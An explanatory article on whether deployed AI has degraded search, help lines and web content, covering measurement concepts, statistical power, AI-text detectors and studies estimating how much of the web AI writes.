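# Has deployed AI made everyday information and services worse? The evidence and how to measure it

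## What counts as degradation, and what would show that AI caused it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or speech on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Companies have since built it into search engines, help lines and publishing tools, and criminals have used it for fraud. Over the same period, many people have come to feel that search, help lines and online content have got worse, and some of them blame AI. Testing that claim requires separate evidence that quality fell and that AI caused the decline.

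People were complaining that Google's search results were getting worse before ChatGPT was released. Fenollosa's *Do you feel like Google search results keep getting worse?* (2022), a blog post from ten months before the release, pointed to a Twitter thread by the investor Michael Seibel that had already drawn thousands of comments. A few days after the release, too soon for ChatGPT to have affected the results, Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll Shows SEOs Split* (2022) said "there are always complaints" about them and asked whether Google or the web itself was to blame. Around the same time, the writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for the decline of online platforms; a Canadian dictionary entry, DCHP-3's *enshittification* (2025), dates it to late 2022.

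A decline in online services after 2022 could have several causes other than language models. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, Doctorow (2024) writes that platforms start out good to their users, then treat them worse once they are locked in, in order to shift value to business customers. Similarly, a US court that found Google to hold a monopoly in general search cited an internal study showing that Google could lower the quality of its search without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Another possible cause is the affiliate-link spam reported in a study that Fortune (2024) covered.

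### Degradation and its channels

Degradation is a fall in the quality of information or service that people receive, compared with what they would have received if the AI had not been deployed and everything else had stayed the same. That alternative is called the counterfactual. Suppose a phone company's chatbot fails a customer. The customer is worse off if the company would otherwise have paid someone to take the call, but perhaps not if it would have left them in a queue until they hung up.

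AI can affect the quality of information and services in four ways. It produces content, such as web pages and product reviews. It comes between people and sources, as when Google shows an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, usually above the links. It replaces staff who used to answer the phone. It also helps fraudsters write convincing messages in large numbers.

AI is also used to find and filter bad content. When complaints about search spread in 2022, Search Engine Journal reported Google's reply that its automated processes keep spam and machine-created content from influencing results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses language models to label samples of posts that may break its rules, about 15 times faster than human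 reviewers alone and at less than a tenth of the cost. People are exposed only to what gets past the filters. If AI doubles the scam emails sent to a person from 100 to 200 a month, but a better filter raises the share it stops from 90% to 96%, the number reaching the inbox falls from 10 to 8.

### Prevalence, exposure, quality, consequence

People often conflate four quantities when they argue about AI and the web. Prevalence is the share of items (pages, emails, reviews) that AI wrote or substantially edited. Exposure is how often people see or use those items. Quality is how well an item serves the person who uses it. Consequence is the effect on that person, such as a wasted minute or a wrong dose of medicine.

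Prevalence and exposure can differ widely. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the web pages an automated crawler can collect contained AI-written text in August 2026. The figure was 27.5% on the sites that the rest of the web links to least and 11.6% on the few hundred most central ones. Links are only a rough guide to visits, but someone who mostly visits large, well-known sites probably sees less AI text than the 24% figure suggests. Confusingly, Dobi and colleagues use "prevalence" for the share of *views* that went to rule-breaking posts, which is a measure of exposure.

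Heavy use is not a sign of quality either. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that when a bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing gave users very poor results, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again, and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Fewer clicks can also mean better results, because a person may leave a results page without clicking when the page has answered the question. In a ranking test described in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), the click measures improved while the predicted rate of such satisfied departures fell.

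The loss from degradation can then be written as a sum over channels:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{c} N_c \times s_c \times (Q_c^{\text{without}} - Q_c^{\text{with}})$$

For each channel *c*, *N* is the number of uses, *s* is the share of uses that AI affects, and the bracket is the average quality of those uses without AI minus their average quality with it. If AI improves a service, the bracket is negative and reduces the total. Prevalence affects the total only through *s*.

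A toy case of 1,000 searches makes the point. Let quality be the chance that a search ends in a good answer.

| | AI text common, seldom met | AI text rare, often met |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pages that AI wrote | 25% | 1% |
| Searches that end on such a page | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of a good answer without AI | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of a good answer with AI | 66% | 50% |
| Good answers lost per 1,000 searches | 2 | 40 |

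With a quarter of the web written by AI, the loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 2 answers. With only one page in a hundred written by AI, the loss is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 40 answers, because those few pages rank high for popular questions and answer them badly. The answers would also need to be weighted by their consequences, since two lost answers about drug interactions may matter more than forty about film times. Adding up losses across several channels also requires a common unit, such as minutes or money, and choosing that unit involves a value judgment.

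Even a loss of 2 good answers per 1,000 searches can matter. The US desktop users in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) averaged 98 Google searches in two weeks, or about 2,500 a year. At that rate, each would lose five good answers a year, and a hundred million such people would lose half a billion. This is diffuse harm, a loss too small for most individuals to notice or report but large when added up over many people. Complaint counts measure it poorly. Even at Pinterest, where the harms are much more visible than a mediocre search result, Dobi and colleagues found that measured exposure correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

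### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that AI caused a loss comes in six kinds, and research on AI Overviews offers an example of nearly all of them. From weakest to strongest:

1. An anecdote shows that something can happen. Screenshots of absurd search results belong here.
2. An opinion survey shows how many people believe that quality has fallen. They may be right, but they may also be repeating what they have read.
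3. A trend follows a measure over time, and its close relative, the simple comparison, sets people who met the AI beside people who did not. In browsing data from panel members, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found clicks on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Its authors say that they cannot make causal claims from this.
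4. An audit samples the AI's output and checks it, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) does for the summaries' sources and for the fidelity of their claims. It gets closest to quality itself. But an error rate of, say, 5% is degradation only if people would otherwise have read something more accurate.
5. A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or place that gave AI to some and not to others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages, which the rollout of AI Overviews had presumably not touched, and put the loss at roughly 100 million search visits a month.
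6. A randomised experiment assigns people to the AI or to its absence by chance, so that nothing else should differ between the groups on average. Agarwal and Sen did this with a browser extension that silently removed AI Overviews for 374 people and left them in place for 396 others.

The order is for causal claims only. A careful audit can be worth more than a natural experiment with a bad comparison group.

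A before-and-after trend ranks low as evidence of cause because it combines the effects of everything that changed. For example, a support line's satisfaction score might drop from 78 to 74 in the two years after a chatbot arrives. If the score had already been falling by 1.5 points a year, it would probably have fallen 3 of those 4 points without the chatbot. If the company also shortened its opening hours, that may explain the remaining point. National series such as the American Customer Satisfaction Index have the same weakness. A flat trend is no more informative, since an improvement elsewhere can hide harm from AI.

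The natural experiment is meant to remove the effect of other causes by subtracting the change where AI did not arrive from the change where it did. This works only if both would have changed by the same amount without AI. Agarwal and Sen object to the Wikipedia comparison because some other shock in the same months may have affected one language more than another. For instance, if English speakers adopted chatbots sooner than others, the estimate would attribute the effect of that to AI Overviews.

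The experiment makes it possible to check a simple comparison of searches with and without AI Overviews. Among people who saw Google as usual, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a click to an outside site, against 50% of searches without one, a gap of 22 points. When the experiment removed the overviews from the same kind of search, the figure was 54%. The overview therefore accounts for about 18 of the 22 points, and most of the remainder presumably reflects the kind of question that triggers one. The simple comparison was not far off, but only the experiment could show that. Clicks to outside sites fell by 38% where an overview appeared, a figure that Agarwal (2026) later revised to 39.8%.

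Fewer clicks hurt publishers but not necessarily the people searching, who reported the same satisfaction in both groups. Randomisation also can't detect harm to the web as a whole, because both groups search the same pages. If AI Overviews deprive publishers of visitors and their pages get worse over several years, both groups will be affected equally and the experiment will show no difference from that decline.

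### When "no effect" means a small study

The unchanged satisfaction scores raise a recurring problem in this subject, which is how to interpret a result that is not statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect, yet *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* reports that around half of published papers, across several fields, draw that conclusion. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that true effects are hardly ever exactly zero, so the useful questions are what direction the effect has and how big it is.

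A study's statistical power, the probability that it will find an effect that really exists, depends on its size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, but as *Replication of null results* points out, studies with that power still miss one real effect in five.

The required size follows in a few steps, which Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out. With *n* people in each of two groups, and a standard deviation σ (the typical spread between individuals), the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To count as significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, 2.8 in all. Writing *d* for the true difference in standard deviations and solving for *n* gives

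$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded the constant up to 16 to make it easier to remember. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
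| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Reading the table from right to left gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would reliably detect. For Agarwal and Sen's two groups, it is about 0.2 standard deviations, and somewhat more once dropouts are counted. If answers on their five-point satisfaction scale had a standard deviation of one point, the survey would most likely have missed a rise or fall of a tenth of a point caused by AI Overviews. The result is still evidence against a large effect in either direction.

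For a success rate, the formula becomes 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the difference, where *p* is the average of the two rates. In the toy case, an experiment could detect a loss of 40 answers per 1,000 with about 2,100 searches in each group. Detecting a loss of 2 per 1,000 would take around 830,000 in each group, and more in practice, because searches by the same person resemble one another. To show that a harm is negligible, researchers should instead use an equivalence test, in which they fix in advance the largest loss they would call negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything bigger.

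In early 2011 a large US search engine split 2.2 million users into two equal groups and deliberately gave one group worse-ranked results for 47 days. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, found that the degraded group was active on 4.500 days on average, against 4.515 for the other group, a drop of about a third of one percent (p = 0.004). The users with worse results were no more likely to abandon the search engine. The p-value implies an effect of roughly 0.004 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes about a million people per group by the formula, so the experiment was only just large enough. The effect was small partly because few queries had a change in the top three results, where most people look, although almost every query had some change in the top ten.

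Measures closer to the task changed much sooner. Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day, as people rephrased failed searches, while sessions per user took almost two weeks to show a significant fall.

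## How much of the web is written by AI

Estimates of how much of the web AI writes range from 10% to about 50% in 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol, the EU police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Even the highest of the 2026 estimates is well below that. The estimates differ mainly because the studies count different things. They also depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, and its mistakes can make an estimate too high or too low.

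### How detectors work

An AI-text detector scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Most of the evidence on how much of the web is AI-written comes from two detectors, a trained classifier called Pangram and a statistical test called Binoculars.

To train Pangram, a neural network that detects AI-generated text, Emi and Spero (2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*) start with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, which people almost certainly wrote. A language model writes a "mirror" of a human text, such as another essay with the same title, and the network learns to tell originals from mirrors. Because each pair shares a subject, the network has to rely on style. Most pairs soon become too easy for the network to learn anything from them, so Emi and Spero run the partly trained network on more of the human documents, generate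 mirrors of those it misclassifies as AI, and train it again.

Binoculars needs no examples of AI text. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and mostly choosing probable ones, so its text tends to look predictable to other language models too. Predictability alone is a poor test, though. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. To a model that has not seen the request, those sentences look odd enough to pass for human writing. Binoculars allows for this by dividing the oddness of the text by the oddness one would expect if a language model had written it:

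$$B = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\log p_{1,i}(x_i)}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_{1,i}(v)\,\log p_{2,i}(v)}$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens, *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that two similar models give to each possible token *v* at that position. The numerator is the average surprise at the tokens actually used. The denominator is the second model's average surprise at the tokens the first model predicts. A strange subject raises both, so the ratio stays low for AI text, while human text scores around 1. Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

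In tests by Hans and colleagues, the detector Binoculars identified over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a setting that wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000. But it also flagged 3 of 11 famous documents as AI-written, including the US Constitution, which language models have largely memorised and can therefore predict.

### Where detectors fail

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it catches, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly labels as human. A stricter threshold raises specificity but lowers sensitivity. Both rates also depend on the text being tested, so neither is a fixed property of the software.

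Short texts contain little evidence for a detector to use. On English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of pages with 500 to 900 characters of text as AI-written, compared with 1.3% of those with 1,800 or more. Open Pangram, a version of Pangram that anyone can download and run, needs at least 50 words.

AI text is even harder to detect in languages other than English. In a collection of AI texts in eight such languages, the open version of Pangram caught 36% and Binoculars would have caught about 15%. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) attributes the weakness of Binoculars to the way its models split words into fragments. In non-Latin scripts, and in languages with many accented letters such as Czech and Polish, the fragments are smaller and the probabilities the models assign to them are less stable. Pangram 4, the company's paid detector,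 caught 71% of the same texts, so many of those the open version missed did contain detectable signs of AI.

Newer language models can also be harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used language models as detectors. Their average accuracy was 80% on texts from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and 73% on texts from the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that detectors built for older models often perform poorly on newer ones, although it found that some built for one GPT model worked well on another.

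Commercial detectors seem to have kept up better, at least with unedited text. The marketing agency Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. It reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that none of three commercial detectors missed more than 5% of any model's articles. Results are less consistent for text that people write together with a language model. When Visokay and colleagues tested essays and scientific texts of this kind, open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%.

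Web pages also cause more false alarms than tidy test collections do. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the detector open Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a test collection. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from 2019 to 2021, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

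### Correcting the count

Researchers can estimate the true share without knowing which flags are wrong, as long as they know the two rates. Let *p* be the true AI-written share and *f* the share that the detector flags. Flagged pages consist of the AI pages that it catches and the human pages that it fails to clear:

$$f = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *p* gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

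$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Take open Pangram's specificity of 95.5% on English-only pages and its sensitivity of 72% on RAID, a test collection that consists largely of texts from models of 2023. Suppose that it flags 300 out of 1,000 pages:

$$p = \frac{0.30 + 0.955 - 1}{0.72 + 0.955 - 1} = \frac{0.255}{0.675} \approx 0.38$$

The correction raises the estimate from 30% to 38% because the detector missed 106 of the 378 AI-written pages and wrongly flagged only 28 human-written ones.

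Now suppose that it flags only 80 of the 1,000:

$$p = \frac{0.08 + 0.955 - 1}{0.675} = \frac{0.035}{0.675} \approx 0.05$$

This time the correction lowers the estimate, from 8% to 5%. Human pages account for 43 of the 80 flags because there are so many of them, while the detector misses only about 15 AI pages. At these error rates, false flags and missed AI pages cancel out when about 14% of pages are flagged. A flag on a single page is therefore weak evidence when AI text is rare, even if the total is easy to correct.

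The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the rates used to calculate it. Pangram's developers trained the open model on part of a collection called EditLens, and Visokay and colleagues left that collection out when they measured the model's sensitivity. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity from about 73% to 90%. In the first example, a sensitivity of 90% would bring the corrected figure back down from 38% to 30%.

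### Five million pages

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate form of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a large part of the public web roughly once a month. From each snapshot, they drew sites at six levels of connectedness, including all of the few hundred best-connected sites. They then sampled pages within each site, keeping only those with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those containing English.

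To estimate specificity, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when so little AI text was online that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They checked this by running Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged. They estimated sensitivity from test collections, because nobody knows which recent web pages AI wrote.

The correction is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows that range to the values that fit the observed flags. The unknowns include each detector's error rates and the AI share for each combination of language, page length, type of domain and connectedness. Uncertainty about the error rates therefore widens the range for the final estimate. The model also lets the error rates shift once after 2021, because later pages contain new kinds of text. It weights each combination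 by its number of pages in the whole snapshot.

The estimated AI-written share was 23.6% in August 2026, with a 95% probability under the model that the true share was between 22.9% and 24.4%. Growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is more common on some parts of the web than others. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without English, though the second figure is much less certain. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% on the best-connected domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain almost none of that gap. The two least-connected groups of domains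 hold 70.5% of the pages and account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. Fifteen versions of the model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, but all of them assumed that the detectors' error rates shifted only once. When Visokay and colleagues let the rates keep drifting in a smaller trial, estimates of the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. The data did not show which assumption was right, because a rise in flagged text can result from more AI text or more false alarms.

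Binoculars was meant to help distinguish between those explanations, but on real web pages it did little better than chance. In the latest snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages flagged by open Pangram, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. The model also implies that AI had written about 2% of pages in December 2021. The true figure was probably close to zero, but an error of that size is small compared with the 24% estimate.

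### Pew's 10% and Graphite's 50%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the US-based Pew Research Center found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also using Common Crawl and open Pangram. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, the same as Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found for new websites in the Internet Archive. But only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random subset.

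Pew counted a page as AI-written if it scored 0.2 or more on open Pangram's scale from 0 to 1. This is a low threshold, since *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as a sign of AI editing and only higher scores as a sign of full AI authorship. Pew chose the threshold to match the results of a paid detector, Pangram 3.3, which it ran on 62,370 of the pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but they would often agree by chance because both classed the great majority of pages as not AI-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

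The totals from the two detectors rose together, which makes it less likely that the growth reflects only an increase in open Pangram's false alarms, although the same company built both. Changes in style, which can be measured without a detector, also suggest that AI writing has grown. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes on pages dated after ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Some of that increase could come from people picking up the habit from chatbots.

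Graphite estimated the share of *new articles* written by AI from a sample of 55,400 English-language articles and listicles in Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text was, and averaged the results of three AI detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

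Each detector flagged fewer than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT and, on average, missed fewer than 2% of the AI-written test articles. With error rates this low, the correction formula barely changes the 50% estimate. But Graphite measured the misses only on articles that AI wrote from a simple prompt, not on AI drafts that a person had reworked.

### Reconciling the figures

| | Visokay and colleagues | Pew Research Center | Graphite |
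|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 24%; 33% of English-only pages | 10%; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release | about 50% |
| Pages counted | any language, at least 500 characters of main text | all sampled English-language pages | English articles and listicles of at least 100 words |
| Period | everything in the August 2026 snapshot | everything in the July 2026 snapshot | articles published in early 2026 |
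| Counted as AI | generated or edited | generated or substantially edited | most of the text |
| Correction for detector errors | yes | no | no |

Pew looked only at English pages, which contain more AI text than pages in other languages, so the restriction should have raised its figure. The fair comparison is between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English pages, which is a wider gap than the one between the headline figures.

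Much of the difference between the 33% and 10% estimates comes from what counts as a page. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out that Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less use for AI. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl pass the 500-character test. If the rest contained no AI text, 33% of the longer English pages would be about 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that open Pangram would flag 13–19% of pages in such a broad count. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range, so something else must also contribute to the difference.

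The threshold is one possible explanation. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of the English-only pages in the other study. Pew's threshold may have been stricter in practice, or the menus and footers Pew left in the text may have lowered the scores. Either would also make the detector miss more AI text.

Correcting for detection errors would close some of the remaining gap. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 72%, the formula raises Pew's 10% to 0.09 / 0.71, or nearly 13%. The true sensitivity at Pew's threshold is unknown, and if it is below 72%, the corrected figure would be higher still. These differences could plausibly account for the whole gap, but it is hard to say how much each contributes because neither study scored the other's pages.

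Graphite's 50% is higher mostly because it covers only articles published in a given period, while Pew's 10% and the 24% from Visokay and colleagues cover everything online at one moment, including pages from long before ChatGPT. Pew's 35% falls in between because it covers everything dated since November 2022. If the number of articles published each year was steady, Graphite's series averages roughly 40% over about the same period, close to Pew's 35%.

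AI's share of all web pages can keep rising even when its share of new pages is flat. Suppose that new pages replace a random fifth of the web each year and that AI writes half of them. If AI has written 10% of all pages, its share will rise by 0.2 × (50 − 10), or 8 percentage points, over the next year. If it has written 24%, its share will rise by 0.2 × (50 − 24), or about 5 points. The share keeps rising towards 50%, but more slowly each year.

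Yet Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up during the period when Graphite's flow was flat. Pew's uncorrected counts show the same acceleration. The AI share on .com pages rose 1.7 percentage points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and 3.9 points over the following year.

New articles therefore can't explain all of the growth. Businesses and clubs may be using AI for pages that Graphite's article filter leaves out, which would fit with growth being concentrated on poorly connected sites. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, or replacing pages faster than before. A rise in the number of human-written pages wrongly flagged as AI could produce the same pattern. The agreement between the two studies of existing pages doesn't rule this out, because both rely on open Pangram.

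### Readers and quality

None of these figures measures how often people read AI-written pages. The nearest substitute in the data is PageRank, which estimates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. Across all of Visokay and colleagues' snapshots, the best-connected group of domains held about 4% of the pages but 30% of the PageRank. Weighting pages by PageRank would therefore bring the AI share below 24%. But people also reach pages through search engines, apps and bookmarks, and Common Crawl misses pages behind a login, including much of social media. Graphite suspects that AI-written articles get less traffic than human ones, but has not measured the difference.

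The figures also don't measure whether the pages are worse. A detector responds to style, so it can label both a careful guide that its author tidied up with a chatbot and an invented product review as AI-written.

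## Whether AI-written material is worse

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the web as a whole got worse as AI text spread. They drew 33 monthly samples of newly archived websites, dated August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with only one page from any site, and kept English pages containing a paragraph of at least 100 words. They used the paid detector Pangram 3 to estimate each month's AI share, which rose from about zero to 35%.

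### Six complaints about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues picked six complaints about AI text that were common in online discussions. For each complaint, they chose a measure and tested whether it rose or fell with the AI share from month to month. They also asked US adults whether they agreed with each complaint.

| Complaint | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | US adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
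| Ideas and viewpoints are narrowing | similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 (p = 0.004) | 60.9% |
| False information is more common | share of checked claims that evidence refuted | −0.19 (p = 0.27) | 65.1% or 75.1% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) | 72.0% |
| Articles no longer link to sources | links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (p = 0.48) | 69.9% |
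| Text is longer but has less content | how far a compression program can shrink the text | −0.02 (p = 0.89) | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | three-character sequences that pairs of pages share | 0.24 (p = 0.17) | 83.0% |

A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities have a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means that they have none. Only similarity in meaning and positive tone had a statistically significant correlation with the AI share. Running six tests makes a fluke more likely, but both results remain significant at a stricter threshold that allows for this (0.05 / 6, or about 0.008).

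Some of the measures only roughly match the complaints. The link count includes links to other pages on the same site, so it can't show whether articles cite outside sources. Two pages can share many three-character sequences because they use the same words, even if their authors sound nothing alike.

The survey had 853 participants, about 300 for each complaint. The published shares on false information are 75.1% agreeing, 14.3% neutral and 20.6% disagreeing, which add up to 110%. Either 65.1% agreed or only 10.6% disagreed, so a clear majority agreed in both cases. The paper's appendix repeats the 75.1%, but its pooled results fit 65.1% better. Excluding neutral answers, people who rarely use AI agreed with the six complaints 88.3% of the time, and regular users 76.2%. If "rarely" means monthly or less, the average across both groups is just under 80%. The table's figures give 79.6% if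 65.1% agreed about false information and 81.6% if 75.1% did.

Attitudes to AI made an even larger difference. People who think AI is bad for society agreed with the complaints 91.3% of the time, against 71.1% for everyone else. Their dislike of AI may have influenced their answers, or bad experiences with AI text may have caused the dislike. All six statements described a decline, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. The true level of concern is therefore probably somewhat lower.

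### What the null results can rule out

The four nonsignificant results are too imprecise to show that the public is wrong, though The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* contrasts the survey with the web data under the heading "Public perception doesn't match the data".

With 33 monthly points, a study can reliably detect only strong correlations. To find the limit, statisticians convert a correlation *r* to artanh *r*, which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* points. As with group averages, the true value must be 2.8 standard errors from zero for an 80% chance of a significant result:

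$$r_{\min} = \tanh\left(\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{33-3}}\right) \approx 0.47$$

The correlation for similarity in meaning only just reached that size. A study like this would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 60% of the time. For style, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.54, so the link between AI text and uniform style could be as strong as the one for meaning.

The interval for factual errors, which runs from −0.50 to 0.16, is little evidence against a strong link between AI text and falsehood. The study checked so few facts that even a large difference in accuracy would have produced only a weak correlation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online each checked five pages, searching for evidence and marking each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. As The Decoder points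 out, that makes about 250 pages in total, or fewer than eight a month.

Suppose that 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false, and 10% of those on AI-written pages. If the AI share rises steadily from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. But with at most 38 claims checked each month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by nearly 4 percentage points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate is then about 0.13, and detecting that reliably would take more than 400 months of data. AI pages could have twice the error rate of human ones, and this test would miss the difference about nine times out of ten.

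Dolezal and colleagues report direct comparisons of AI pages with human pages for similarity and tone, but not for errors. Comparing errors this way would have made better use of the same fact-checks. They also had several people check some of the same claims to measure how often the checkers agreed, but they do not report the agreement rate.

The definition of an error was also narrow. It covered only claims that evidence clearly refuted, so it excluded vague or uncheckable ones. Dolezal, quoted in The Decoder, raised the possibility that AI is "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims".

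### Similarity and tone

The results for similarity and tone are statistically clearer, but a trend alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. If new websites became more commercial after 2022, for instance, their tone would have become more upbeat with or without AI. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so the 33 months provide less independent evidence than is assumed in calculating the p-values.

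Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids the problem of trends over time. On a scale where 1 means that two pages match in meaning, the average similarity was 0.070 between AI pages, 33% higher than the 0.053 between other pages. Two random AI pages still have very little in common. The difference in tone was much larger: AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. However, people may choose AI for the kinds of pages that were always cheerful and alike, such as advertisements for small businesses.

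*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, because it compares news articles with AI imitations of them. The imitations, written by the language models Llama and DeepSeek, contained fewer names and numbers than the human articles and had a more positive tone, which suggests that AI does make writing more cheerful. They could also make the news more varied in meaning, the opposite of the web-wide result on similarity.

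Neither change clearly harms readers. A cheerful page can still give the right answer, and good instructions for descaling a kettle should be similar. Similarity does more harm when people need a range of views, such as when they are choosing a school or deciding how to vote.

### Reviews, shared answers and news

The writing quality of a product review matters less than whether the writer was ever a customer. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million reviews of businesses posted on the website Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. They compared reviews from the week before and the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, rather than trying to detect AI text. They used verified reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, as the comparison group for unverified ones, which are easier to fake.

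After these events, the share of unverified reviews giving one star rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the share giving five stars fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little of it. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack their competitors. But better models could also have helped genuinely unhappy customers write complaints. Neither the length of the reviews nor their similarity to one another changed significantly, so the text doesn't show which explanation is right.

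For a business with 100 reviews, 40 of them unverified, the effect is about a seventh of one extra one-star review. The total effect of AI on reviews could be much larger, because the estimate covers only the first week after each event and Trustpilot had already removed the fakes it caught.

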